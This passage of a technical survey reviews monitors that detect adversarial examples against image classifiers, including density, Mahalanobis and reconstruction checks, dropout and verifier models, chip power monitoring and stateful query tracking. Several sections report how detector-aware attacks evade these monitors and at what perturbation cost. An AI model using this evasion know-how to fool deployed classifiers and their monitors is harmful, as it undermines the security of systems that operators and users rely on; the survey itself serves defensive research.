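Most activation detectors work the same way. Developers pick a layer, often the last one before the logits, run the training images through the model and record the activations. They then fit a statistical model to the activations of each class. When a new input arrives, the detector checks how well its activations fit the predicted class and raises an alarm if the fit is worse than a threshold.

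Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, measured the fit with a kernel density. With $\phi(x)$ for the input's activations, $t$ for the predicted class and $X_t$ for the training images of that class, the score is

$$K(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|} \sum_{s \in X_t} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(s) \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Each training image contributes a number between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 if its activations nearly match the input's. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly this number falls with distance. For a class with three training images and a $\sigma$ of 2, an input at distances 1, 2 and 3 from them scores 0.42, while an input at distances 4, 5 and 6 scores 0.007. A bandwidth that is too small gives low scores to ordinary inputs that fall between training images, and one that is too large gives high scores to almost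 every input.

The Mahalanobis detector comes from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018). It describes each class by its average activations, $\mu_c$, and uses a single covariance matrix, $\Sigma$, to describe how activations vary around these averages. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

$$M(x) = \min_c\; (\phi(x) - \mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (\phi(x) - \mu_c)$$

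The inverse matrix gives a deviation less weight in directions where clean activations vary more. If the variance is 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another, a deviation of 1 adds 0.01 to the score in the first direction and 100 in the second. Euclidean distance, which the kernel density uses, would count both deviations equally. The full version of the detector also makes a small change to the input before scoring it and combines scores from every layer using weights learned from examples of attacks.

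Local intrinsic dimensionality estimates how many directions the data spread out in around a point. If the data lie along a line, doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours inside it. On a flat sheet the number quadruples, and each further dimension doubles it again. The detector estimates this growth from the distances between an input's activations and those of its nearest clean neighbours, and treats a high value as suspicious. *Out of Distribution Detection and Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2021), a paper on medical image analysis, states the underlying assumption that adversarial inputs occupy low-probability regions scattered densely through the space of activations.

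### Density scores under attack

Feinman and colleagues expected an attack to move an image's activations away from those of the true class and towards those of the wrong one, without quite reaching them. They followed a few MNIST images through an attack step by step. The density under the true class fell and the density under the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the point where the predicted label changed. They acknowledged that their detector might fail if the activations ended up very close to those of the wrong class.

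Carlini and Wagner compared the density score of each CIFAR-10 test image with that of its closest adversarial example. In 80% of pairs, the adversarial example scored higher, meaning it fitted the wrong class better than the original image fitted its own. A monitor that flags low density would therefore tend to rank such attacks as safer than clean images.

Feinman and colleagues had found the opposite with other attacks. The last row of the table comes from Carlini and Wagner's test, and the other rows come from Feinman and colleagues.

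| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Average $L_2$ size | Pairs in which density fell |
|---|---|---|
| One large step (FGSM) | 2.74 | 70.1% |
| Many small steps, stopping when the label changes | 0.48 | 76.4% |
| Many small steps, continuing well past that point | 2.14 | 98.8% |
| Strong changes to selected pixels (JSMA) | 3.45 | 91.5% |
| Changes to as few pixels as possible | 2.70 | 92.4% |
| Smallest possible $L_2$ change | about 0.17 | about 20% |

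Perturbation size probably explains part of the difference, since the attack in the last row made changes 3 to 20 times smaller than the others. It can't explain all of it, because FGSM lowered the density less often than the other attacks that made similarly large changes. The classifiers also differed. Feinman and colleagues' network was 82.6% accurate on clean images, and Carlini and Wagner's was 91.5%.

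The attack that continued well past the boundary is the most likely to produce confident errors. Feinman and colleagues also measured the network's uncertainty by switching off random activations and recording how much the predictions varied. This attack raised the network's uncertainty on only 4% of images but lowered the density of nearly all of them. A detector that combined the two measurements had an AUROC of 95.4% against it. Activations can therefore reveal a confident error that an uncertainty score would miss, provided the attacker pushes the image further past the boundary than necessary.

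The arithmetic of the last layer suggests why smaller attacks are so hard to detect. The logit for class $i$ is $w_i \cdot \phi(x) + b_i$, where $\phi(x)$ is the layer's input activations, $w_i$ is a list of learned weights and $b_i$ is a constant. For the wrong class to overtake the true one, the activations have to move in the direction $w_{\text{wrong}} - w_{\text{true}}$, which the classifier also uses to tell clean images of the two classes apart. Any successful attack therefore makes the activations look more like the wrong class along this direction. A detector has to rely on other changes the attack makes to the activations, or on the attack pushing them further than it needed to, and a minimal perturbation does little of either.

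The density detector caught zero-knowledge attacks on MNIST. An attacker who had the detector's parameters still evaded it, but the average $L_2$ size of the perturbation rose from 2.05 to 3.81, large enough that people begin to notice something wrong with the digits. An attacker who had only a separate 5% of the training data evaded it just as well.

### Detectors trained on inner layers

A team can train a second neural network to tell clean activations from attacked ones, instead of choosing a formula for normal activations. One such detector that Carlini and Wagner tested takes as input the output of a CIFAR-10 classifier's first block of layers. It caught 99% of simple attacks such as FGSM. Against their stronger attack, the best version they could train caught 81%, with a false alarm rate of 28% on clean images. They expect that a defender would need a rate well below 1%.

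Another design puts a simple classifier after each of several layers and accepts an image only if all of them do. In the original tests on ImageNet, the first stage caught 80% of attacks with no false alarms, but those tests used an older attack. When Carlini and Wagner tried the design on CIFAR-10 with the stronger attack, the first stage caught 56% with a false alarm rate of 40%, and the complete series flagged 98% of clean images. Adding stages increases false alarms. Five independent stages that each flag 40% of clean images would together flag 92%.

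These failures came from attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. An attacker with access to the parameters of the detector on the first block could evade it completely while increasing the average perturbation only from 0.169 to 0.227. People still could not tell the altered images from the originals.

### Giving one image the activations of another

A small perturbation can control a model's internal activations as well as its predicted label. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) took pairs of unrelated photographs, a source and a guide, and altered the source so that its activations at a chosen layer came close to the guide's. They changed no pixel value by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, and to a person the result still looked like the source, with no trace of the guide.

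The alterations did not target any particular label. Yet in tests on 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs, the network never gave the altered image its original class, and it assigned the guide image's class in 95 of them. Other networks assigned the guide's class to between 97% and 100% of altered images.

Sabour and colleagues then tested whether the altered images' activations looked unnatural. In 71% to 91% of pairs, depending on the network, the three training images with activations most similar to the altered image's were the same three as for the guide. For a stricter test, they fitted a normal distribution to 15 of each guide's 20 nearest neighbours and compared the altered image's likelihood with that of the other five. A separate test compared the directions from each image to its neighbours. The altered images were inliers in both of these tests. A density or distance detector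 that reads only the matched layer would therefore have very little to detect, whichever formula it used.

When Sabour and colleagues reconstructed pictures from the activations, however, the early layers gave something closer to the source and the later ones something closer to the guide. A monitor that reads several layers might detect this conflict. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018) describes a detector that finds the training images with the most similar activations at each layer and checks whether their labels support the prediction. The paper tests it with attacks of the kind Sabour and colleagues had introduced. Some images got past the detector, but people found them ambiguous or saw that the wrong class was now actually in the picture. This is encouraging, because an attack that has to change what people see is much less useful to someone trying to go unnoticed, but the result comes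 from the inventors' own attack.

The imitation also works best on the network it was made for. On average, 54% of Sabour and colleagues' altered images fooled another network, and that network usually did not choose the guide image's class.

### Features that share directions

Recent work offers an explanation of how a faint change to the pixels can supply so much evidence for another class. Networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. The directions that stand for different features then have to overlap. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, describe what happens when a network reads feature $j$ from the activations $h$. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, the network gets

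$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\, (v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It usually stays small because most features are inactive in any one natural image. But if 100 features each overlap with the target feature by 0.1, an attacker who raises each of them by 0.1 adds $100 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 1$ to the reading, the same as raising the target feature itself by 1.

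Stevinson and colleagues first tested this on small networks with artificial data, where they could calculate the best perturbation in advance. The perturbations PGD found pointed in nearly the same direction as the calculated ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (identical directions give 1 and random ones about 0). When each class had its own dimension, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. In image classifiers, the overlaps between classes also helped predict how an attack would affect classes it was not aimed at. The correlation was 0.89 when CIFAR-10's ten classes were squeezed into two dimensions, but only 0.16 with ten dimensions. Superposition is therefore enough to make a network vulnerable, but Stevinson and colleagues do not regard it as a necessary cause.

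Superposition may also help explain why Ilyas and colleagues' network could learn real classes from perturbed images whose labels looked wrong. Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that the perturbations contain overlapping mixtures of features the network finds useful. If so, a monitor can't treat the resulting activations as noise, because they carry some of the same evidence as real images of the wrong class.

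Superposition may also help defenders. Even when interference makes the logits look ordinary, the activations as a whole can contain a combination of features that no natural image would produce. Stevinson and colleagues therefore expect attacks that exploit interference to lie outside the natural data.

Gorton and Lewis studied the activations of ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They counted the active features in 100,000 clean images and in the same number of images altered by each of two attacks, FGSM and PGD. In the last block of layers, clean images activated 126 features on average, FGSM images 128 and PGD images 351. The standard errors imply that the count for clean images has a standard deviation of about 22, so the PGD average is roughly ten standard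 deviations above the clean average. An alarm based on this count would probably catch nearly all of those PGD images but do little better than guessing on FGSM images. FGSM images stood out more in the first layer, where they activated 46 features on average, against 36 for clean images. Gorton and Lewis did not build such an alarm, and an attacker who knew about it might be able to keep the count down.

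### When covariance-based distances find attacks

The Mahalanobis detector also benefits from disturbances that the classifier ignores. Kamoi and Kobayashi sorted the 512 activation directions in their CIFAR-10 network by how much clean images varied along them. The first nine accounted for about 70% of the variance. A simple classifier using only these nine was 94.1% accurate, the same as with all 512, while one using only the other 503 was 20.5% accurate.

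Kamoi and Kobayashi built a version of the detector that used only those 503 directions and ignored the classes, measuring distance from the overall average. Against four types of attack, its AUROC was between 90.9% and 100%, within a percentage point of the original detector's. So although the Mahalanobis detector's formula refers to classes, the detector hardly depends on whether an input fits its predicted class. It mostly measures variation in directions where clean images vary very little, which Euclidean distance hardly reflects.

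Whether an attack causes such movement is hard to predict. Lee, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2022), in *Gradient-Based Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared several detectors on a CIFAR-10 ResNet. The table gives their AUROCs. BIM is the many-step version of FGSM.

| Attack | Intrinsic dimensionality | Mahalanobis, basic version | Mahalanobis, full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 90.06% | 81.69% | 99.95% |
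| BIM | 99.21% | 87.09% | 100.00% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 76.47% | 74.51% | 92.79% |
| Towards the least likely class | 85.17% | 62.32% | 92.10% |
| PGD | 67.48% | 56.27% | 75.98% |

The full Mahalanobis detector was perfect against BIM but mediocre against PGD, even though the two attacks differ mainly in where they start. In the comparison of 16 detectors on ImageNet, however, the Mahalanobis detector caught PGD better than any other attack. A team can't assume that an attack that was easy to detect on one model will be easy to detect on the team's own model.

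Part of the problem is that detectors are tuned to particular attacks. Lee and colleagues point out that the Mahalanobis detector did worse on attacks its inventors had not tested, and suggest that it needs retuning for each type. Kamoi and Kobayashi measured the effect by training detectors only on FGSM and testing them on other attacks. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC for DeepFool was 80.6%, compared with 91.4% when its training had included DeepFool. The intrinsic dimensionality detector's AUROC fell further, from 97.0% to 59.8% for BIM on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

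Lee and colleagues' own detector measures how much the network's weights would have to change to accommodate an input. It reached 93% to 98% on the five attacks in the table, but they trained it on examples of attacks too, so these figures don't measure how well it would detect a new one.

In *When Not to Classify*, Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017) argue more broadly that software can detect perturbations people can't see. Their detector needs no examples of attacks. It models the activations of several layers jointly and considers both the predicted class and the class the image may have belonged to before it was altered. They report that it outperforms earlier detectors on MNIST and CIFAR-10, including against the Carlini-Wagner attack. They also point out that detecting an attack can be more useful than classifying the altered image correctly. If only the attacker will see the result, a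 correct classification helps nobody, but an alarm lets the owner block the attacker.

These experiments suggest that activation detectors are more likely to work when an attack overshoots the boundary or disturbs directions the classifier ignores, and when the attacker is not trying to imitate normal activations. Detection should also be easier when clean images are very alike, because smaller disturbances then stand out. This may partly explain why the density detector worked on MNIST's centred digits and failed on CIFAR-10's varied photographs. Medical scans of one part of the body, taken on one type of machine, could offer the same advantage. The same sensitivity could cause false alarms when a hospital replaces its scanner, so a team would need to test the detector on clean scans from every machine the hospital uses, as well as on attacks.

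## Adding checks that compare the input with the prediction

A density or distance detector has little to detect when an attack gives an image activations that are ordinary for the wrong class. A consistency check compares the prediction with separate evidence about the same input and raises an alarm when the two disagree. In the worked example, the reliable feature provided that evidence. Real systems have no ready-made reliable feature, so each design needs another source, such as an image reconstructed from the prediction, altered copies of the input, a second model or the chip's power use.

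### Rebuilding the image from the predicted class

An attacker can alter a picture of an 8 so slightly that people still see an 8, but the classifier reads it as a 3. If software draws the 3 that best matches the classifier's activations, the drawing will lack some strokes that are in the picture. If 40 pixels are white in one image and black in the other, the $L_2$ distance between the images is at least $\sqrt{40} \approx 6.3$, however small the perturbation was. An ordinary autoencoder would redraw the 8, and its error would reflect only the perturbation.

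Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, built such a check into the classifier. Its last hidden layer has a separate group of activations for each class. Once the classifier has made a prediction, the software sets every group to zero except the one for the predicted class, $v_{\hat{y}}$, and a small network $r$ rebuilds the image from what is left. The suspicion score is

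$$d(x) = \lVert r(v_{\hat{y}}) - x \rVert_2$$

Qin and colleagues set the threshold so that 5% of clean validation images exceeded it. For each request, the check adds one run of the small network, which has two hidden layers.

They tested the check on an ordinary convolutional network and on a capsule network, in which each class's group of activations also describes attributes of the object, such as its pose. For comparison, they rebuilt images from an ordinary network's activations without setting any to zero.

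In zero-knowledge tests on MNIST, no FGSM or PGD attack both fooled a classifier and avoided triggering the alarm. Carlini-Wagner attacks aimed at a chosen class did both in 2% of attempts on the capsule network and 8% on the ordinary network. The rate was 47% when the software used all the activations, presumably because the activations for the true class helped it redraw the original digit.

The next table gives the share of attempts in which an attacker who knew the check and had all the parameters produced the chosen wrong label without an alarm. Fashion-MNIST consists of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

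| Network | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule network | 33.7% | 29.8% | 79.2% |
| Ordinary network, predicted class only | 68.1% | 84.4% | 97.9% |
| Ordinary network, all activations | 71.2% | 88.4% | 99.3% |

The capsule network's lower figures are partly due to the classifier, which on MNIST gave the attacker's chosen label in only about half of the attempts. The detector missed two-thirds of those successful attacks.

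Some of the undetected images were no longer adversarial in the usual sense. In *DARCCC*, an earlier version of this work, Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018) found that an attack that evaded the check typically had to make the image resemble the target class. Qin and colleagues saw the same with the capsule network on SVHN, where many house numbers altered to make the network predict 0 had come to look like a 0. An alarm would arguably be wrong in such a case. Qin and colleagues rarely saw this with ordinary networks, which most teams deploy.

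The check also caught some accidental errors. When Qin and colleagues changed the contrast of MNIST digits, the capsule network misclassified 92% of them, and every error raised an alarm. The ordinary network misclassified 72%, and errors on 33% of the digits raised no alarm.

Photographs are harder because the software has to reconstruct the whole image, and the predicted class contains little information about the background. Qin and colleagues got the check to work on CIFAR-10 with a capsule network that was 92.2% accurate, but they doubt that the method suits ImageNet.

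### Searching for the best match in every class

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, went further and replaced the classifier itself. They trained a separate generator for each digit. The generator $G_c$ turns a short list of numbers, $z$, into a picture of class $c$. For each new image, the software searches for the $z$ that gives the closest picture, and scores the class by

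$$\ell_c(x) = \max_z \left[ -\frac{\lVert G_c(z) - x \rVert_2^2}{2\sigma^2} - \text{penalty}(z) \right]$$

The penalty discourages unusual values of $z$, and $\sigma$ sets how much a mismatch counts. The model predicts the class with the highest score, which is by definition the class that fits the image best.

This design guarantees a minimum size for any successful perturbation, which is easiest to show without the penalty. Suppose an image of a 7 is at distance 3 from the closest generated 7 and 6 from the closest generated 1. A perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can move the image at most $\epsilon$ away from the generated 7 and $\epsilon$ closer to the generated 1, so an attacker needs a perturbation of at least $(6-3)/2 = 1.5$ to make the 1 the better match. With the penalty included, Schott and colleagues calculated an average guaranteed minimum of 0.69 on MNIST. Their best attacks needed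 a median $L_2$ perturbation of 2.3, compared with 1.1 for an ordinary network.

The result depends heavily on the distance. For $L_2$ perturbations of up to 1.5, the model stayed 80% accurate under all attacks combined, while the ordinary network dropped to 8%. When attackers could instead change each pixel by up to 0.3, the model also dropped to 8%. That limit permits an $L_2$ size of up to 8.4, far beyond what the guarantee covers.

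Low confidence is also more informative in this model. If no class fits an image well, a constant in the probability formula brings the class probabilities closer together. Schott and colleagues started from random noise and tried to produce images that a model would classify as a 1 with at least 90% confidence. They succeeded with ordinary and adversarially trained networks, but not with this model.

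The method requires a lot of computation. For each class, the software tries 8,000 random values of $z$ and then takes 50 steps to improve the best one. With ten digits, each request requires more than 80,000 generated pictures. A preliminary version for CIFAR-10 was only 54% accurate. Schott and colleagues also caution that the search stops attackers from computing gradients, so the measured resistance may be too high.

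### Repeating the prediction on altered copies

A check that takes less computation is to run the classifier again on a slightly changed input and compare the two predictions. Slight blurring should leave a correct prediction unchanged but disrupt a perturbation that depends on exact pixel values. This works better for errors made by a narrow margin than for confident ones.

In the earlier logit-margin example, the true class led by 6 logits, and each 1/255 of pixel change shifted the lead by 4 towards the wrong class. Suppose blurring removes half of the perturbation's effect. At 2/255, the wrong class leads by 2 before blurring and trails by 2 afterwards, so the label changes and the check raises an alarm. At 4/255, the wrong class's lead drops from 10 to 2. The label stays the same, but confidence falls from 99.995% to 88%, so a check that compares probabilities could still detect the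 attack. At 8/255, the lead drops from 26 to 10, and the model is practically certain of the wrong class both before and after blurring.

Carlini and Wagner tested a blur that replaces each pixel with the average of a 3 × 3 square. On MNIST, it stopped 80% of low-confidence attacks from causing a misclassification. High-confidence attacks survived the blur if the perturbation was three times as large. An attacker who knew about the blur needed the same average perturbation as without it, because a fixed blur is mathematically one more layer of the network.

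Feature squeezing, designed by Xu, Evans and Qi, uses several such simplifications. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes it as a test of whether predictions stay stable after operations such as smoothing the image or reducing its bit depth, which leaves fewer brightness levels. Each simplified copy requires another run of the classifier.

Reducing the number of levels can leave the average size of a perturbation unchanged. If software rounds pixel values from 0 to 255 to eight evenly spaced levels, the levels are about 36 apart. A change of 4 disappears in eight of nine pixels, but the ninth jumps by 36, so the average change is still 4. Rounding can remove more of a perturbation on MNIST because nearly all its pixels are close to black or white. Schott and colleagues found that rounding to pure black and white raised an ordinary network's accuracy from 0% to 64% when attackers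 could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. But for $L_2$ perturbations of up to 1.5, the same rounding lowered accuracy from 8% to 3%.

*Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) proposes a variation on the same idea: sliding a mask across the image and flagging the image if the prediction is unstable as different parts are hidden. An 8-pixel mask that moves 4 pixels at a time has 49 positions on a CIFAR-10 image, so this check would need 49 extra runs of the model per image.

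### Repeating the prediction with dropout

The uncertainty measure that Feinman and colleagues used changes the network instead of the image, with a technique called dropout. On each run, the software sets a random half of the activations in a layer to zero. If $p^{(r)}$ is the list of class probabilities from run $r$ of $R$, the uncertainty is

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r} \lVert p^{(r)} \rVert_2^2 - \Bigl\lVert \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r} p^{(r)} \Bigr\rVert_2^2$$

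This is zero if all the runs agree. If 29 of 30 runs assign a probability of 1 to one class and the last assigns a probability of 1 to another, it is 0.064.

Carlini and Wagner used 30 runs and a threshold of 0.02, so a single run that confidently disagreed was enough to raise an alarm. On MNIST, the check caught 96% of simple attacks, with a false alarm rate below 1%, and 75% of high-confidence attacks. The drop fits Feinman and colleagues' result for attacks that continue well past the decision boundary. Operators who want to catch confident errors can therefore expect a detection rate closer to 75%, and the check takes 30 times as much computation as a single prediction.

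Carlini and Wagner found the dropout detector the hardest to evade of the ten they tested. Their first attack designed to evade it mostly failed, and if they had stopped there, the detector could have seemed secure. A better attack succeeded 98% of the time, but it raised the average $L_2$ perturbation on MNIST from 2.05 to 3.68, close to what people notice. On CIFAR-10 the perturbation also grew several times larger but stayed invisible.

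Keeping the parameters secret made little difference. An attacker with a similar network, trained on different data, still evaded the check on 90% of attempts, and on 98% with perturbations averaging 4.23.

### Getting a second opinion

A second model can provide the evidence instead. The service runs both models on each request and raises an alarm if they disagree. The second model does not have to be right, because an attack gets through only if both models give the same wrong label.

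How often this happens depends on transfer, the tendency of an attack made against one model to fool another. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks of the same design on separate halves of the data. Attacks made with access to only one network fooled the other 98% of the time. The average perturbation was 5.1, about two and a half times what an attacker needed with full access. A second copy of the same design forces attackers to make larger changes, but it offers little protection once they do. Crawford and colleagues' results for larger perturbations on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this.

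An altered image that fools two networks may still trigger an alarm, because the networks can disagree about the wrong class. When Sabour and colleagues' altered photographs fooled a second network, that network usually chose a different wrong class from the first.

A second model that works differently from the first is much more useful. Schott and colleagues measured accuracy under transferred attacks with $L_2$ perturbations of up to 1.5. An ordinary MNIST network was 14% accurate, and a model with one generator per class was 94% accurate. If both had received the same altered images, they would have disagreed on at least 93% of those that fooled the ordinary network. Even a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training image, was 90% accurate. It is easy to add for standardised images but would be far too inaccurate for varied photographs.

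When the two models disagree on a clean input, the monitor raises a false alarm. Two models that are each 95% accurate can disagree on as many as 10% of clean inputs. A team can reduce false alarms by alerting only when the second model gives the first one's label a very low probability, but more attacks then get through.

Both models still take the same pixels as input, and someone who uploads a file controls all of them. A second sensor or data source can be harder for an attacker to alter. For example, a driver-assistance system could compare the speed limit it reads from a sign with the limit on a map, which an attacker can't change by putting a sticker on the sign. A bank could compare a document check with the customer's account history. However, the two sources sometimes differ without an attack, such as during roadworks, and the comparison doesn't help if the attacker can edit the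 second source or if the system falls back on the first whenever they conflict.

### Training a second model on attacks

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, trained a second model specifically as a verifier. The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier and learns to give the correct label to images altered to fool both models. The classifier itself does not change. If the classifier predicts $\hat{y}$, the suspicion score is

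$$A(x) = 1 - p_{\text{verifier}}(\hat{y} \mid x)$$

Each class has its own threshold, set at the score that 5% of clean images exceed. The check adds one run of the verifier.

The design uses its "signatures" only during training. For each class, the software selects up to 256 activations that best distinguish genuine members from attacks aimed at that class. Training then favours attacks whose activations resemble those of genuine members.

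Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked the verifier directly and measured what share of successful attacks it accepted. They ran the tests on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, which has larger photographs than the other two. When the attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255, the verifier accepted 51% to 58% of them, depending on the dataset and attack. Four simpler detectors, including maximum confidence, energy and a version of the Mahalanobis distance, accepted 97% to 100% when attacked in the same way.

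The verifier improved detection, but more than half of the attacks still got through. It caught only 22% of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 at a 1% false alarm rate. At the thresholds used in practice, it flagged 5.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images.

Nearly all the benefit came from training on attacks designed to account for the verifier. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, removing this training raised the share of accepted attacks from 54% to 99.8%. Removing the signatures improved detection slightly, lowering the share of accepted PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 from 57% to 51%, but it made the verifier less accurate on clean images. A team copying the design for its detection rate could leave the signatures out.

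The protection did not carry over reliably to attacks limited by $L_2$ distance. With a limit of 3, the verifier accepted 96% of attacks on CIFAR-10 and 95% on SVHN, but only 38% on STL-10. On CIFAR-10 it flagged these attacks less often than clean images. Image size may explain the difference between datasets. Changing every value in a 32-pixel-square image by 8/255 produces an $L_2$ distance of 1.7, so a limit of 3 allowed larger changes than any in training. The same change to a 96-pixel-square image, the original size of STL-10 photographs, produces a distance of 5.2. If Vashagh and Razavi-Far used the STL-10 photographs at full size, the $L_2$ attacks on them were small compared with the changes allowed in training.

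### Moving a detector to a new classifier

A check that depends on a network's activations stops working when the network is replaced. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far moved a detector between three common image networks without adapting it. Its AUROC under detector-aware attacks was 30%, well below chance. If a team updates a classifier but keeps the old detector, the detector may therefore rate attacks as safer than clean images.

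The detector summarises the network's activations at four depths, measures how similar the summaries are to one another, and uses the pattern of similarities to estimate the probability of an attack. It is only loosely a consistency check, because it compares stages of processing with one another rather than the image with the label. To move the detector to a new network, the software keeps the old network running alongside the new one and uses the old network's activations as a reference for small corrections to the new network's activations. Each request therefore requires an extra run of the old network.

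The moved detector had an average AUROC of 87.7% across all experiments, compared with 84.0% for one trained from scratch on the new network. Moving the detector helped most on SVHN, where its AUROC was 93.8%, compared with 81.9% for the one trained from scratch. With only 1% of the usual training data, training from scratch worked better.

These attacks were probably weaker than those in *Learning to Verify*. The moved detector had an AUROC of 84% against a single-step attack and 91% against one with 100 steps. More steps should make an attack better at evading a detector, so the extra steps probably served mostly to fool the classifier. All the attacks were also limited in how much they could change any one pixel. At a fixed threshold, the detector correctly classified only 71% of images as clean or attacked, which is far too few for a usable alarm.

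### Measuring the chip's power use

Small devices often run a model that their owner has licensed and can't inspect. *AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) monitors such a model by measuring its chip's power use, which varies with the numbers the chip processes. Before deployment, it records the power use for clean inputs of each class, picks one recording per class as the template and calculates how closely the others match it. For each new input, it compares the chip's power use with the template for the predicted class and raises an alarm if the match is unusually poor.

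The tests covered three small models on two microcontrollers, using FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks on images and spoken commands. In 318,400 tests, the check had 40 misses and no false alarms. On the chip, the check adds about 1.6 milliseconds to a prediction that takes about 1 millisecond. Sending the measurements to another chip over a slow connection can take most of a second.

These results are far better than any others in this section, but there are reasons to be cautious about them. The formula Paul and Zuzak give for their statistical test divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of reference recordings. With 100 recordings and their threshold, this formula would flag nearly two-thirds of clean inputs. They report no false alarms, so their software presumably does something else, and a team would need to find out what before copying the method.

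An experiment meant to explain the detections is also inconclusive. Paul and Zuzak altered images of 0 so that the model classified them as 6, and showed that the altered images' activations were far from those of ordinary 0s. Genuine 6s would also produce activations far from those of 0s, so the comparison doesn't show that the altered images looked abnormal for the class the model predicted.

The detector-aware test was weak because the simulated attacker could only reduce the perturbation until the alarm stopped, and by then the model classified the input correctly. A more capable attacker might imitate the activations of the predicted class, as Sabour and colleagues did on larger networks, and the power use could then look normal. Temperature, ageing and model updates also change a chip's power use, so the owner has to repeat the recordings periodically.

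### How the designs compare

The percentages in this table have different denominators. Qin and colleagues divided by all attempted attacks, while the verifier's figures are percentages of only the attacks that fooled the classifier.

| Design | What it compares | Extra cost per request | Result when the attacker knew of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding from the predicted class | The input and a picture rebuilt from the prediction | One run of a small network | Strong test: 30–79% of attempts succeeded unnoticed on capsule networks, 68–98% on ordinary ones |
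| One generator per class | The input and the best match in each class | Over 80,000 generated pictures for ten classes | Broad test, MNIST only: 80% accurate for $L_2$ changes up to 1.5, 8% for pixel changes up to 0.3 |
| Blurring | Predictions before and after blurring | One run of the classifier | Strong test: no protection |
| Feature squeezing | Predictions on the input and simplified copies | One run per copy | Rounding alone, MNIST only: helped against limited pixel changes, not against $L_2$ changes |
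| Dropout | Predictions with different activations switched off | 30 runs of the classifier | Strong test: 98% evaded it, with larger perturbations |
| Verifier trained on attacks | The prediction and a second model's probability for it | One run of the verifier | Strong test: 51–58% accepted for pixel changes up to 8/255, 38–96% for $L_2$ changes up to 3 |
| GraphRectify | Activations at four depths of the network | One run of the old network | Moderate test: AUROC of 88%, limited pixel changes only |
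| AdvScan | Power use and the template for the predicted class | About 1.6 milliseconds on the chip | Weak test: no evasions, but the attacker could only shrink the perturbation |

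## Tracking related queries over time

Apart from the batch tests, the monitors described so far examine one request at a time, so they can catch an adversarial example only after the attacker has finished making it. An attacker without a copy of the model often has to find a working perturbation by trial and error on the live service. This search produces hundreds or thousands of nearly identical queries, and a monitor that stores past queries can detect the search before it succeeds.

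### Why the search takes so many queries

An attacker with the model's parameters can compute how a small change to each pixel would affect the output. An attacker without them has to estimate this by querying the service with many slightly different versions of the same image, because each answer gives very little information. Suppose there are two classes, the true class's logit is 6 higher than the other's, and a small change to the image reduces the gap to 5.9. If the service returns scores, the attacker sees confidence fall from 99.75% to 99.73% and knows the change helped, but if it returns only the label, the attacker can't tell.

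*Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports how many queries six attacks needed against an undefended ImageNet classifier. When any wrong class counted as success, the lowest average was 346 queries for attacks that could see the model's scores and 645 for attacks that could see only its labels. Attacks aimed at a chosen class averaged between 13,237 and 15,425 queries.

Most of these queries resemble one another because the final image has to stay close to the original. Li, Shan and colleagues (2022) found in *Blacklight* that consecutive attack queries were 20 to 380 times closer together in $L_2$ distance than ordinary ImageNet images. Each query alone may look like an ordinary photograph, and the model may even classify it correctly.

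The monitor compares individual queries instead of averages, so ordinary traffic does not dilute this pattern as it does in a drift test. However, ordinary traffic creates more chances for a coincidental match. If two unrelated images have a one-in-a-billion chance of matching, a new image has a 0.1% chance of matching at least one of a million stored images.

### Measuring the distance to earlier queries

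Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector for services that return only labels. A neural network, the encoder $E$, turns each image into 256 numbers. Training teaches it to give similar numbers to an image and a slightly rotated, shifted or brightened copy, and different numbers to unrelated images. For each new query $x$, the software finds the 50 nearest queries $s_1, \dots, s_{50}$ from the same account and computes

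$$D(x) = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50} \lVert E(x) - E(s_i) \rVert_2$$

A low value raises an alarm. Chen, Carlini and Wagner set the threshold so that 0.1% of CIFAR-10 training images would raise an alarm if they arrived in random order. After an alarm, the service clears the account's stored queries and bans the account.

They measured how many alarms an attacker would set off while producing one adversarial example. One attack used an average of 14,720 queries and set off 288 alarms. Another used 325,200 queries and set off 6,377. Both set off about one alarm for every 51 queries, the highest rate this detector allows, since it needs 50 stored queries for comparison. Their most effective detector-aware attack succeeded 76% of the time and set off an average of 97 alarms, so the attacker would still have lost about 97 accounts.

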